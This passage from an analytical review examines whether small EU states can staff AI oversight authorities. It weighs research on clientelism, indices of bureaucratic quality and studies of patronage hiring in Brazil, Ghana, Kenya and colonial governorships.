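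Others who make the case offer less evidence. Hassan (2025), who recommends small states to investors, asserts that they can overhaul their regulations within months and that this benefits industries such as AI. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) bases its case on supercomputers, data centres and investment, mostly in countries such as Singapore, Switzerland and Sweden, which have well over three million people.

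AI could also do some of the work that a small state has too few officials to do. *AI governance crucial for small states, technology becomes strategic infrastructure*, a commentary on the Cypriot news site SigmaLive, predicts that AI will automate routine procedures, speed up document handling and improve regulatory oversight. This would ease the scale problem more than quick decisions would, because it would reduce the minimum number of staff an authority needs. The authority would still need someone able to judge the results, and it might depend on tools from the companies it regulates.

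Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, is much less hopeful, and writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that data protection authorities in small island states have between one and five technical staff. A small state buying a digital identity system may find only two credible sellers, and its contract may be too small to matter to them. Shareef thinks very small island states will never be able to audit frontier models, the most capable AI models, by themselves, so regional bodies should share the work.

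Shareef also writes from experience, and both practitioners can be right. Short lines of communication help a government choose a policy and divide up responsibilities, but they don't help it test a model. A small state could gather all its decision-makers in one room and still have nobody there who can analyse training data. Those decision-makers will also include the ministers whose departments the authority may have to investigate.

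Small governments may not even be quick. Jugl and colleagues cite research on small administrations that become rigid because a few senior officials keep so many decisions to themselves. The AI Act's August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities is a fair test of speed, because naming an authority takes political agreement and hardly any engineering. If small states are quicker, they should have met the deadline more often than large ones.

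### Does smallness breed clientelism?

In a small country, a politician may know the voter who wants a job, the voter's family and how they usually vote. In *Clientelism in small states*, Veenendaal and Corbett (2019) studied the effects of this familiarity in 22 Caribbean and Pacific states with fewer than a million people. They did fieldwork in 15 and conducted more than 200 interviews, mainly with political elites.

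They found that politicians and voters deal with each other face to face, with little need for the brokers who arrange such exchanges in large countries. Each vote also counts for more, because electoral districts in these states typically have fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, compared with more than 700,000 in the United States. A family with forty votes has far more influence in the smaller district, so voters can press politicians hard for favours. Finally, both sides can easily check whether the other has kept the bargain. An academic in St Kitts and Nevis said that when someone asks to buy land, the minister finds out which party the applicant's relatives support. Public jobs are among the most valuable favours because there are few private employers.

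The two regions have very different histories. Caribbean states mostly have stable two-party systems, while many Pacific states have weak parties or none. Yet clientelism works in much the same way in both, which makes it harder to explain by local culture or party organisation alone.

But the study can't show that small size causes clientelism, because all 22 states have clientelist politics and there are no large states for comparison. Veenendaal and Corbett accept this, taking the link as established in these regions and asking how it works. They also can't separate the effect of a small country from that of small electoral districts. They suggest only as a hypothesis that their argument extends to Europe, though they find similar accounts of Cyprus, Iceland and Malta.

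Jugl and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of size by choosing three small states that differ in almost everything else. Malta is a fairly rich European island state with two dominant parties, Samoa is a much poorer Pacific state where a single party long ruled, and Suriname is an ethnically diverse South American country with coalition governments. They reasoned that a problem shared by all three probably comes from their size. In 71 interviews, they found that personal favours bypassed formal procedures in all three. In Malta, the law allows political appointments only to top positions, but in a small administration those positions carry great influence. In Suriname, parties staff whole ministries from their own ethnic group, and some officials draw a salary without coming to work.

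This design rules out explanations that apply to only one of the countries. Many larger countries have patronage too, so it doesn't rule out causes that the three share with them. The study also isn't independent support for Corbett and colleagues, who also found patronage in Malta, Samoa and Suriname. Both studies list 21 interviews in Suriname and 27 in Samoa and cite overlapping fieldwork, so they seem to rest largely on the same interviews.

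Statistical comparisons cover far more countries but measure something different, mainly how well public services perform. *Finding the Golden Mean* (Jugl 2019) tests how population affects the effectiveness of public services. It argues that performance improves as countries grow, because they gain economies of scale, and then declines when they become too large to run well. *Country Size and Public Administration* (Jugl 2022) combines worldwide indicators with a comparison of Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany, and concludes that medium-sized countries may have the best chance of high performance. However, Jugl and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Rose that found size had no effect on many public-service outcomes, and they describe the few studies of size and corruption as contradictory.

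Even if Jugl's curve is right, it provides little evidence about clientelism. Small states would perform worse than medium-sized ones even if none of them had patronage, because each has to support a minimum team with a smaller population.

### Estonia and Luxembourg

Small size does not make clientelism inevitable. Estonia and Luxembourg usually do well in international corruption rankings, and Jugl's *Small States, Smart Solutions* presents them, along with Barbados, as laboratories of good governance. Luxembourg is the better example because Estonia, with 1.4 million people, exceeds the one-million population limit that Veenendaal and Corbett used.

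Luxembourg has the closeness that is supposed to cause clientelism. Bossaert (2019) describes its administration as one of proximity and a lack of anonymity, where the same people meet repeatedly in different activities. If its officials still mostly apply the rules impersonally, closeness alone isn't enough to produce clientelism.

One reply is that Luxembourg is a small state but not a small society. Randma-Liiv recounts that the anthropologist Burton Benedict argued this in the 1960s, citing the country's close ties to its neighbours. Nearly half of its workers now commute from France, Belgium and Germany, so employers can recruit well beyond the people everyone knows. This reply defends the theory by limiting it to isolated societies, but it does little to explain Estonia.

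Wealth might explain more, though not every case. Corbett and colleagues treat Liechtenstein as a partial exception to the pattern of favours because the state can afford very cheap or free education and health care for everyone, so people have less need to go through a politician. But Malta's income per head was about $44,000 in the comparison by Jugl and colleagues, almost three times Suriname's, and its politicians still traded favours. Coalition government does not explain every case either. Estonia and Luxembourg have it and Malta does not, but Suriname has it too, and its coalition parties divide the ministries among themselves.

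Barbados is both one of Veenendaal and Corbett's 22 clientelist states and one of Jugl's model countries. A country can apparently have clientelist politics and still run some things well, as one would expect from research on pockets of effectiveness.

The evidence therefore fits the weaker claim made by Jugl and colleagues, that small size makes patronage more likely. A government can resist patronage, and Randma-Liiv, writing from Estonia, warns against using smallness as a "cheap excuse" for it. But a government has less control over the size of its labour market. Even if Estonia hires purely on merit, it still has to find its 20 specialists among 1.4 million people.

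## What the indices of bureaucratic quality measure

To tell merit-based administrations from patronage-based ones, researchers need comparable evidence on how countries hire. In the early 1990s they usually relied on ratings that commercial firms sold to investors. *Bureaucracy and Growth* (Evans and Rauch 1999) gives two reasons to distrust these ratings. The firms said little about how they chose their raters, and raters who knew that a country's economy was booming were likely to rate its officials highly too. The ratings could therefore show a link between good bureaucracy and growth that came only from the raters' bias.

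Evans and Rauch asked experts to describe bureaucracies rather than rate them. Between 1993 and 1996 they collected answers from 126 scholars, local officials and staff of international organisations about 35 developing countries, including Greece, Portugal and Spain. Each expert named the four agencies with the most power over economic policy and described them as they were between 1970 and 1990. Some questions covered how many senior officials had entered by examination, how long they stayed and how high they could rise. Others covered how their pay compared with that of private managers, moves between government and business, and whether graduates of the best universities saw a public career as their best option. Evans and Rauch combined ten such items into a "Weberianness Scale", on which Kenya scored lowest, at 1.00, and Singapore highest, at 13.50.

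Countries with higher scores grew faster over the twenty years (a correlation of 0.67). Wealth doesn't easily explain this, because the scores were almost unrelated to income per head at the start (a correlation of 0.05). After allowing for income and schooling in 1965, each extra point on the scale was associated with about 16 percentage points more growth over the period.

Much of this result comes from East Asia. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan all scored 11 or more and grew very fast. When Evans and Rauch added a variable marking those four, the standardised effect of the scale fell from 0.615 to 0.247 but remained statistically significant. It lost significance when they also marked Africa or Latin America. Hindsight is another problem, because experts answering in the mid-1990s knew which economies had done well. Asking about examinations and length of service reduces that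 problem but does not remove it. A later article, also titled *Bureaucracy and Growth*, questions and qualifies the idea that Weberian bureaucracy raises growth.

Population size did not determine how Singapore or Uruguay ran its economic agencies. Singapore had fewer than three million people for most of the period and had the highest score, while Uruguay, with a similar population, scored 4.50.

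Greece scored 10.00, the same as India and Spain, while Portugal scored only 5.00. Greece's score seems at odds with the lasting gap Sotiropoulos found there between formal rules and practice, but a country can have entrance examinations and lifelong careers in its economic ministries and still fill other posts through political parties. Portugal also grew faster than its income and schooling predicted, while Greece grew more slowly than predicted.

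The scale also gives a country a higher score if its officials rarely move to and from business. An AI authority that hired engineers from industry for three years at a time would therefore do badly on that item, however good the engineers were. The scale does not record what the examinations test.

*On mechanisms of meritocratic recruitment* says it is still unclear how merit recruitment leads to better government, and considers competence and impartiality as possible explanations. The difference matters for AI oversight because, if merit recruitment works mainly through impartiality, it should produce officials who are willing to investigate a ministry but may not be able to test its software.

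### Asking experts who gets the job

Two newer surveys from the University of Gothenburg in Sweden cover patronage more directly. The Quality of Government Institute asks specialists on each country's administration how often skill and merit decide who gets a public job, and how often political connections do. Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, asks its experts to what extent appointments in the state administration are based on personal and political connections instead of skills and merit. The five possible answers range from all appointments to none.

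V-Dem's Clientelism Index combines answers to questions about vote-buying, whether public spending favours particular groups, and whether parties win support through favours or through their programmes. It does not cover how officials are appointed, so a country whose ministers put old university friends in charge of agencies could score badly on a measure of appointments and still score well on this index.

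Some experts rate more strictly than others, so V-Dem uses a statistical model to adjust for how each one uses the scale. It publishes a range around each estimate, which is wider when the experts disagree. Using only the middle value leaves out this uncertainty.

Newspaper articles often leave out even more detail. The Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus demonstrates how advanced cartelisation erodes democratic resilience from within* calls Cyprus a severe outlier in the EU on the Clientelism Index but gives no score. In *Institutional Erosion In Cyprus*, Tirkides, who was standing for parliament at the time, attributes a "Clientelist State Index" to V-Dem and gives broad bands for groups of countries, but no year or variable name. Cyprus may well be an outlier, but readers can't check this from either article.

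### Indices made from existing ratings

The World Bank compiles Government Effectiveness, one of its six Worldwide Governance Indicators, from existing data. According to *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the six indicators draw on 35 sources, including household surveys, surveys of firms, development banks' assessments and commercial risk ratings. A few, such as the Enterprise Surveys, are the Bank's own. Commercial providers, whose ratings are the kind Evans and Rauch distrusted, are the largest source for Government Effectiveness. They have supplied about 40 per cent of its country-by-year observations since 1996, and surveys have supplied about a third.

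Government Effectiveness covers perceptions of public services, the civil service, how policy is made and carried out, and the credibility of the government's decisions. Hiring is a small part of that. Before the 2025 revision, the World Bank included questions on whether bureaucracy hinders business and whether goods and services reach people efficiently. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that uses the indicator, lists the competence of the civil service and its exposure to political pressure among the factors in a document titled *Government Effectiveness Indicator*. The Bank's 2025 definition no longer mentions independence from political pressure.

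The calculation has three steps:

1. The Bank converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.33.
2. It averages the answers within each source, so a source with twenty relevant questions counts no more than a source with one.
3. A statistical model then estimates how much error each source contains and gives more weight to the precise ones. The result is a score between roughly −2.5 and 2.5, with a confidence interval.

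Jiang and colleagues checked how much the scores depend on these choices. They left out each of the 35 sources in turn, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.96 or above. Weighting all the sources equally gave correlations of at least 0.97. So the scores don't depend heavily on any single source. But if most raters share the same mistaken view of a country, removing one changes little, and the shared mistake may enter the scores as if it were information. Jiang and colleagues accept that different experts' judgements may overlap.

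The scores can also lag behind events. When a source publishes nothing new, the Bank reuses that source's last value, and some of the surveys run only every three to five years. Jiang and colleagues advise against using the indicators to judge particular reforms.

The *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration 2024*, from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, combines 82 measures from 17 sources for 120 countries. The measures include expert opinions, official statistics and governments' assessments of themselves. On each measure the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1, so a score shows how a country compares with the others, not whether it is good enough for any particular task.

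The School groups the measures into 16 themes and averages the themes without weights, so each is worth one sixteenth of the total. One theme is recruitment practices, which draws on the two Gothenburg surveys. A government that filled every post through the party could therefore lose at most about 0.06 of the total on that theme, though it might also lose points on other themes, such as integrity. The 2024 index uses the Quality of Government Institute's survey from 2020.

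Each country gets a grade from A to D for how much data it has, rather than a margin of error. The Blavatnik School of Government warns against reading much into small differences.

The Blavatnik Index and the World Bank's set of indicators also share four sources, V-Dem, the Rule of Law Index, the Bertelsmann Transformation Index and the Global Corruption Barometer, so they are not independent. When the two agree on a country, it may partly be because both include the same opinions.

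### Scores for ten countries

The Government Effectiveness figures below come from *European Union*, a country table on the website HistorySaid. The site labels them 2025, but the World Bank's December 2025 release ends in 2024, so the year is uncertain. The Blavatnik Index does not cover Cyprus or Luxembourg, and the table omits Government Effectiveness figures for Portugal and Slovenia.

| Country | Government Effectiveness (about −2.5 to 2.5) | Blavatnik score, 2024 (0 to 1) | Blavatnik rank for people and processes (of 120) | Blavatnik data grade |
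|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.11 | 0.83 | 4 | B |
| Luxembourg | 1.94 | – | – | – |
| Ireland | 1.77 | 0.70 | 57 | B |
| Estonia | 1.39 | 0.78 | 2 | A |
| Germany | 1.06 | 0.77 | 33 | D |
| Cyprus | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| Malta | 0.36 | 0.63 | 70 | C |
| Greece | 0.23 | 0.67 | 30 | A |
| Portugal | – | 0.72 | 18 | C |
| Slovenia | – | 0.70 | 18 | B |

Small states appear near both ends of the Government Effectiveness column. Luxembourg and Estonia score higher than Germany, while Malta and Cyprus score well below it, and Greece, with about ten million people, scores lowest. The Blavatnik School of Government likewise found no strong correlation between its scores and population. That finding doesn't refute Jugl's argument that medium-sized countries do best, because a simple correlation can miss a pattern in which scores rise with population and then fall.

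The gaps between adjacent scores in the table may reflect only measurement error. Suppose, for illustration, that the Greek and Maltese scores each have a standard error of 0.2 and that their errors are independent. The difference between them would then have a standard error of about 0.28, more than twice the observed gap of 0.13, so the scores would not show which government is more effective. The gap of 1.58 between Luxembourg and Malta would still be large.

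Yearly changes are even easier to misread. Percentage changes have no useful meaning on this scale, because its zero does not mean "no effectiveness". *European Union* reports that Greece rose by 54.2 per cent and Estonia by 10.3 per cent, but Estonia gained more points, about 0.13 against about 0.08 for Greece.

Some disagreements between the two indices are too large to be noise. Ireland ranks above Estonia and Germany on Government Effectiveness but below both on the Blavatnik Index. It does poorly there on "people and processes", where it ranks 57th. This measure combines recruitment, the representation of women, the openness of procurement data and the existence of certain administrative IT systems. A government can deliver good services and impress investors without publishing its contracts in the approved format. Ireland's score also doesn't measure whether its officials are good at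 buying software.

Greece is slightly behind Malta on Government Effectiveness but slightly ahead on the Blavatnik Index, where its best result is 22nd for national delivery, which includes digital services and tax administration. This may be because Greece has introduced online services faster than it has changed opinions of its government, or because online services are easier to count than the quality of the decisions behind them. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

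Cyprus's rank depends heavily on what an index measures. According to the Cyprus Mail (2026), the country ranks 30th in the world on the 2025 Rule of Law Index but 49th on the Corruption Perceptions Index. The Rule of Law Index includes factors that have little to do with patronage, such as low crime (where Cyprus scores 0.85 out of 1), as well as corruption in the legislature (a poor 0.43). The Corruption Perceptions Index covers only public-sector corruption. Neither rank shows much about whether Cypriot agencies hire on merit.

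### Readiness for AI

The best-known index designed for AI is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. In the 2024 edition, the part on government covered national AI strategies, rules on data and ethics, digital services and general adaptability, and it reused the World Bank's Government Effectiveness score. The index measured technical skills in the country's workforce as a whole, not specifically in government.

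None of this measures whether a public authority can oversee anything. A government could publish a strategy, move its forms online and rise in the ranking without employing one person who can check a CV-ranking tool for bias. A ministry that runs good digital services probably employs some engineers, but they build systems for the government, while an inspector has to find faults in a system that somebody else built, sometimes for the same government.

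Prabhakar and colleagues instead score the content of AI policy. They collect a country's laws, strategies and guidance, and tie every score to the provision that supports it. Among other things, they ask whether the responsible institutions could carry out their commitments. These scores are easier to check than an expert's general impression because another researcher can read the same provision and disagree.

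The paper acknowledges the framework's limits. The framework evaluates what a policy provides on paper, not whether anyone enforces it. A larger AI workforce does not by itself raise a country's score. The framework also treats the EU as a single unit, so Malta and Germany would get the same result.

Isomorphic mimicry makes documents a poor guide to oversight, since a government can write them before it has any staff. Whether governments with high scores on any index make faster progress on the AI Act is a separate question that can be answered only from the new authorities' record.

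### Few raters, whole countries, no technical skill

When few people know a country's administration well, one respondent can noticeably change its score in an expert survey. Evans and Rauch had at least three experts for 32 of their countries and two for the other three. Suppose three experts rate hiring on a seven-point scale and answer 3, 4 and 5, so the average is 4. Replacing the expert who answered 5 with one who answers 2 would lower the average to 3. With twelve experts, the same substitution would lower it by only a quarter of a point.

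In a small state, the experts may also know the officials they are rating. The habit of avoiding open criticism, which Lowenthal called managed intimacy, could make their ratings more favorable, and an old quarrel could make them harsher. A wide range around the estimate shows that experts disagree, but the range does not reveal a bias they share because they all know the minister.

Many small countries have no score. When Evans and Rauch added poorer countries to their sample, they chose ones for which they expected to find at least three experts. The high-income UN members missing from the Blavatnik Index are typically small island nations, European microstates and countries in the Middle East. *Assessing Progress in Sustainable Governance in EU and OECD Countries* (Schiller and Hellmann, 2025) covers 30 countries but omits Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus, the three smallest members of the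 EU. There is therefore less evidence about the countries that should find it hardest to staff an AI authority.

A national score also averages over offices that may have little in common. Evans and Rauch asked about particular economic agencies because earlier case studies had found large differences within countries, but most later indices cover the administration as a whole. If thirty excellent specialists joined an AI authority in a civil service of 30,000, raters would probably not change the country's score. A pocket of effectiveness like the Ghanaian broadband unit would be just as hard to detect.

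For AI, the most important thing the indices miss is technical skill. The Blavatnik Index comes close with its theme on the use of data, which is meant to cover whether governments have the data, information and skills they need. But the Blavatnik School of Government acknowledges that the theme's 13 measures mostly record which official statistics and other data a government publishes. Serbia ranks second on this theme and Slovenia third. The procurement theme has only one measure, how open the purchasing data are, and Ukraine, Paraguay and Kazakhstan lead it. The regulation theme is closer to oversight because it measures whether governments enforce regulations properly, but it covers regulation in general, and an authority can enforce food labelling rules very well without any staff who understand AI training data.

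These indices can still rule out some explanations. Luxembourg's score is evidence against the claim that a small country cannot run an effective administration, and Greece's difficulties are hard to blame on size, because it scores below Malta, which is smaller. But the indices don't show whether a government employs AI specialists or whether patronage has kept them out.

Better figures would be fairly easy to collect. Member states must already report to the Commission every two years on the resources of their AI authorities. If each report also gave the number of specialist posts, how many were filled, how their holders were selected and how many systems they had tested, researchers could compare AI oversight in Malta and Germany directly.

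## Evidence from personnel records, reforms and experiments

Payroll records can sometimes show whether a mayor's relative got a job instead of an engineer, which a country's score on an index cannot. Economists and political scientists have matched government staff lists to party records, family trees and school results, and followed the same officials through elections and reforms.

The main difficulty in studying patronage is that people with political connections differ from other people in many ways. Someone who runs for the local council may be more energetic than the neighbours, or may already work for the town. Council candidates may therefore hold more public jobs than their neighbours for reasons other than favours. To address this, the best studies use cases where luck decides who has a connection, such as an election that a party wins by a handful of votes.

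### Brazilian jobs after close elections

Brazilian law requires an examination for most public jobs, and about 70 per cent of them are filled that way. Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, tested whether political connections still affect who is hired. They traced about two million people who had run for a local council or given money to a local campaign, and looked up their jobs in a register of formal employment for 1997 to 2014. They then compared supporters of parties that had won the mayor's office by 5 percentage points or less with supporters of parties that had lost it by the same margin. Since luck largely decides such close races, the two groups should be alike in everything except their connection to the party in power.

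In the four years after an election, 22.5 per cent of the losing side's supporters had a public job. The winning side's supporters were 10.5 percentage points more likely to have one, an increase of 47 per cent. The whole gain came from municipal jobs, which the mayor controls, not state or federal ones. When the winning party later lost office, its supporters soon lost their jobs.

The jobs look like payment. Bigger donors gained more than smaller ones, and the median donor got back 1.89 reais for every real donated. Shared beliefs don't explain this well, because people who had recently switched to the winning party gained nearly as much as its loyal supporters. The party's supporters in neighbouring towns, who presumably had the same beliefs, gained nothing.

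The size of the advantage depended on the type of job.

| Type of public job | Share of the losing side's supporters who held one | Gain from supporting the winner (percentage points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 2.8% | 5.3 | 189% |
| Lower-level office staff | 5.0% | 3.1 | 62% |
| Skilled front-line staff, such as teachers and nurses | 9.4% | 1.2 | 13% |
| Less skilled front-line staff, such as drivers and cleaners | 4.9% | 1.3 | 27% |

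If an AI authority followed this pattern, its director would be much more likely than its engineers to owe the job to a party. But Colonnelli and colleagues also found exceptions to the averages, with large effects for doctors, chemists and actuaries. Actuaries, who estimate financial risks from statistics, are probably the municipal employees whose work is closest to AI evaluation.

Examinations reduced the advantage of political supporters but did not remove it. Supporting the winner raised the chance of getting a job at the mayor's discretion by 106 per cent, and the chance of getting one that requires an examination by 21 per cent. Fraud may explain some of the 21 per cent, since Brazilian journalists have caught officials handing out answer sheets in advance and changing the list of successful candidates. Supporters may also be more eager to apply when their own party is in charge.

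The study did not measure how well the mayors' supporters did their jobs, but it has data on their qualifications. Among council candidates on the losing side, roughly 40 per cent of those with a degree held a public job that requires one, compared with about 5 per cent of those without. Being on the winning side added 5.4 percentage points for graduates and 6.9 for non-graduates. A degree therefore still mattered far more than a connection, but a connection more than doubled a non-graduate's chance of getting such a job.

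The pattern was similar for previous pay. A win raised the chance of a public job by 15.4 percentage points for the third of candidates who had earned least in the private sector, and by 9.5 points for the third who had earned most. The one exception was office posts that require a university degree, the posts most like those in an AI authority, where Colonnelli and colleagues did not find that less educated supporters gained more.

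The study compares supporters only with other supporters, so it doesn't show whether those hired were worse than the outsiders who would otherwise have got the jobs. Its subjects had also publicly backed a party or given it money. Colonnelli and colleagues mention another Brazilian study, of ordinary party members, that found no significant bias towards the less competent.

### Professional posts in Ghana and Kenya

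Brierley (2020), in *Combining patronage and merit in public sector recruitment*, argues that politicians may have good reason to limit patronage to low-skilled jobs, which help sustain a party machine, because interfering in high-skilled hiring can damage the state's performance. Brierley tested this with records on 17,942 Ghanaian officials, using a change in the governing party to see whose supporters got hired, and found bias towards the governing party's supporters only in low-ranked jobs.

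This result weakens the link between overall patronage and a shortage of experts in technical agencies. A ruling party could give its supporters the driver and receptionist jobs at an AI authority and still hire data scientists through open competition. The country would score badly on a patronage index, but its AI authority might be good.

Brierley's result may depend on the kind of parties a country has, however. LSE's *How party finance shapes the politicised distribution of government jobs* (2022) compares Ghana, whose two main parties have large organisations and clear internal rules, with Benin, whose parties have little organisation and lose members often. It argues that these differences affect whether leaders politicise top executive posts or hiring in the wider bureaucracy. A party with thousands of local activists needs thousands of modest jobs for them, while a loose alliance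 of notables may need only a few good posts, such as the directorship of a new authority.

The absence of party bias also doesn't prove that the best candidate won. Hassan, Larreguy and Russell (2024), in *Who Gets Hired*, studied the payrolls of all Kenyan local governments from 2004 to 2013, which contain nearly 170,000 yearly employee records. An elected council governed each locality together with a *clerk*, a trained manager sent by the central government. Ethnicity is central to Kenyan politics, so the researchers checked whether new employees shared the ethnicity of the council's majority or of the clerk.

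Councils and clerks both favoured their own ethnic groups. Groups that shared the council majority's ethnicity got about four new hires for every one in other groups, and groups that shared the clerk's got seven. When the clerk's post was vacant, councils favoured their own group for both professional and menial jobs. A clerk from a different group stopped this for professional jobs but filled many of them with members of the clerk's own group, while the council continued to fill the menial jobs.

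These vacancies are hard to reconcile with Brierley's explanation. If politicians protected skilled posts because they wanted competent staff, the Kenyan councils should have protected them even when nobody was there to enforce it, but they did not. Someone who looked only for the politicians' favourites would also have missed the clerk's. The same may have been true in Ghana, where data on party ties would not identify a manager's old classmates.

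Ethnicity is a rough measure of favouritism, because a clerk may hire someone from their own group who is also the best applicant. Clerks were also not assigned at random, and councils lobbied for clerks of their own ethnicity. But hiring from the clerk's group did not rise before the clerk arrived, which suggests that the clerk's arrival caused the increase.

Protecting an AI authority from the minister isn't enough if its director can hire friends. In McDonnell's theory, managers of successful offices are free to choose their staff, and the Kenyan clerks had much of that freedom. In a small state, where the director may know every applicant, a panel with foreign members might be a better safeguard than a minister or director acting alone.

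### What a change of party costs

Patronage ties officials' careers to elections, so a change of party can disrupt public services even if the new staff are as good as the old. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) measured this disruption in Brazilian schools by comparing municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost office with those where it narrowly kept it. A change of party lowered pupils' test scores by 0.05 to 0.08 of a national standard deviation.

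In a 2018 draft, Akhtari and colleagues put this effect at about a third as large as that of some of the most successful education programmes, such as smaller classes. The draft covers the 2008 and 2012 elections. Within a year of a change of party, the share of headmasters replaced rose by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers replaced rose by 11.

Some schools in the same towns belong to the state government or to private owners, and the mayor cannot replace their staff. A change of party had no effect on staff turnover or test scores in those schools. This makes it unlikely that a local recession or a crime wave caused the decline. Education spending did not fall, and the effect was the same whether the new party was on the left or the right.

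The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this explained only part of the drop in scores. Staff also reported fewer school programmes, less training and less cooperation with colleagues. An AI authority could suffer in the same way, even if a new minister replaced its evaluators with equally qualified people.

Job security gave municipal teachers only limited protection. About two-thirds had passed an examination and could not easily be dismissed, but the municipality could still move them to another school. Staff turnover after a change of party was two to three times higher in poor municipalities. Akhtari and colleagues suggest this is because politicians there lose fewer votes over bad schools. If so, offices whose failures voters don't notice are the most exposed to this kind of turnover.

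Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian results, then applied the same method to Chilean records and found that a change of party had no effect on test scores. Chilean mayors may have replaced fewer teachers, or schools may have coped better when they did. Either way, the Brazilian figure should not be treated as the typical effect of an election.

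This harm also comes from turnover, which is only one part of patronage. A party that gives jobs to its supporters and then governs for thirty years would cause very little of this disruption, even if its appointments had other problems.

### Connected governors and connected headmasters

Two careful studies reach opposite conclusions about whether a capable official, once appointed, works better or worse when she has a personal tie to the person in charge.

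Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, collected records on all 456 governors who served in 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a politician in London, could appoint governors at will. Xu counted a governor as connected if he and the Secretary of State shared ancestors, both belonged to a group such as the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite school or university. Secretaries of State lasted about three years on average, while governors served fixed terms of six. A governor could therefore gain or lose a connection during his term when a cabinet reshuffle replaced the Secretary of State.

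Connected governors earned 10 per cent more, because they got better postings. The same governor in the same colony raised 4 per cent less revenue a year when he was connected than when he was not. According to *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary for Microeconomic Insights, the main reason was that connected governors gave more tax exemptions to the settler elite. They also invested less in public works.

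Because Xu compares each governor with himself, differences in ability cannot explain the 4 per cent gap. The governor knew how to collect customs duties, but collected them less strictly when a friend was in charge. This supports Dahlström and Lapuente's view that careers matter as well as competence.

In 1930 a reform put the appointment of governors under an independent board, and the gaps in pay and revenue between connected and unconnected governors disappeared. Much else changed in the 1930s, but the Depression hit both groups alike, so it could explain the result only if it changed what a connection was worth.

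Toral found the opposite pattern in Brazilian schools. Politically appointed headmasters became less effective at improving pupils' learning when they lost their political connections. Appointed headmasters were also less likely to be replaced if their schools met a learning target, which suggests that politicians kept the ones who did well. In Toral's surveys, appointed officials had more contact with politicians, and more trust in them, than other officials did.

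One weakness is that a headmaster who loses a friend in the mayor's office may also gain an opponent there, so the school's results may get worse because the old mayor's help is gone or because the new mayor is hostile. Toral's results therefore fit those of Akhtari and colleagues better than they first appear to. In both studies, schools do worse when the people who run them lose their political protection. One can take this as evidence that connections are useful, or as a reason not to make schools depend on them.

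What the patron wanted and could see may explain the contrast with Xu. A Brazilian mayor can read a school's test results and may lose votes over them. A Secretary of State in London relied largely on the governor's own account of a distant colony, and the settlers who gained from the exemptions had little reason to complain. This explanation fits both studies, but it is a guess based on only two.

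On that reading, a trusted appointee is a safer choice for evaluation than for regulation. The interior minister wants a CV-ranking tool that works and will find out if it doesn't. Failures of regulation are harder to notice because nobody publishes a count of the cases that a friendly inspector did not open.

Toral also suggests that political appointments may help most in countries that lack other sources of good administration, such as highly educated staff or strong professional norms. This weakens the argument for using them in the EU, where even the smallest states have well-educated workforces.

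### Different agencies under one government

Ministries in the same government can differ greatly in how many party appointees they employ. *State Capacity, Bureaucratic Politicization, and Corruption in the Brazilian State* (Bersch, Praca and Taylor, 2017) uses data on more than 326,000 civil servants to compare Brazil's federal agencies by their capacity, their autonomy from politics, and the extent to which one party dominated them.

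Taylor's slides on the study, *State capacity politicization and why it matters in Brazil*, report that agencies with fewer political employees had less reported corruption. The benefit was smaller where one party strongly dominated the agency. Taylor suggests that rival parties inside an agency may monitor each other. In a separate article, Bersch and colleagues recommend that Brazil improve or abolish the agencies with many political appointees.

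These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since a party that wants to steal will put its people in the agencies that handle money. Reported corruption also understates the real amount in agencies whose auditors ignore it.

The method may be more useful for AI oversight than the findings. It relies on personnel files instead of experts' impressions, is cheap, and gives a separate result for each agency. A researcher could use it to test whether a country's AI authority differs from its ministries.

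In later work, Katherine Bersch and Francis Fukuyama distinguish two kinds of autonomy: independence from politicians and discretion over how to do the work. CDDRL's *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary of their research, draws on their survey of Brazilian officials to argue against giving every agency the same amount of autonomy. It says policymakers should first find out what a particular agency can do. The AI Act, by contrast, requires every national authority to be independent, including those with hardly any staff.

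### Examinations and job security

A merit system usually combines entrance examinations with secure jobs, so comparing countries with and without such systems cannot show which of the two affects how officials behave. Oliveros and Schuster separated their effects in *Merit, Tenure, and Bureaucratic Behavior* (2018), a survey experiment in the Dominican Republic. They described imaginary colleagues to public employees, randomly varying how each had got the job and how secure it was, and asked how these colleagues would behave.

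The employees expected colleagues who had passed an examination to be more motivated, less corrupt and less likely to do political work for a party. They expected job security to reduce only the political work. The colleagues they judged were hypothetical, and real officials may behave differently. But public employees see how their colleagues are hired and how they behave afterwards, so their opinions are some evidence.

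If they are right, a government that can manage only one reform should start with the examinations. But an AI inspector who campaigns for a party is less worrying than one who drops a case because the minister can ruin her career. The minister may not need to fire her to do that.

IGC's *Local government corruption in Ghana* reports a survey of local officials. Of those who said their mayor had no influence over staff transfers, 34.3 per cent reported corruption in procurement, compared with 49.8 per cent of those who said the mayor had a lot of influence. Officials who distrust their mayor may be more likely to report both influence and corruption, so the gap doesn't prove that transfers cause corruption. But it is consistent with the evidence from the Brazilian schools, where an examination protected a teacher's salary but not her place in a particular school. An AI inspector would need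 protection against being moved to an unrelated department as well as against dismissal.

Examinations don't automatically produce better officials either. Abdul-Nasir Abubakar's doctoral thesis on Ghana's public administration, where he works, concludes that officials hired on merit are not necessarily more professional or independent than political appointees (summarised in Leiden University's *Studying Ghana's civil service*, 2021).

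### Open competitions and audits

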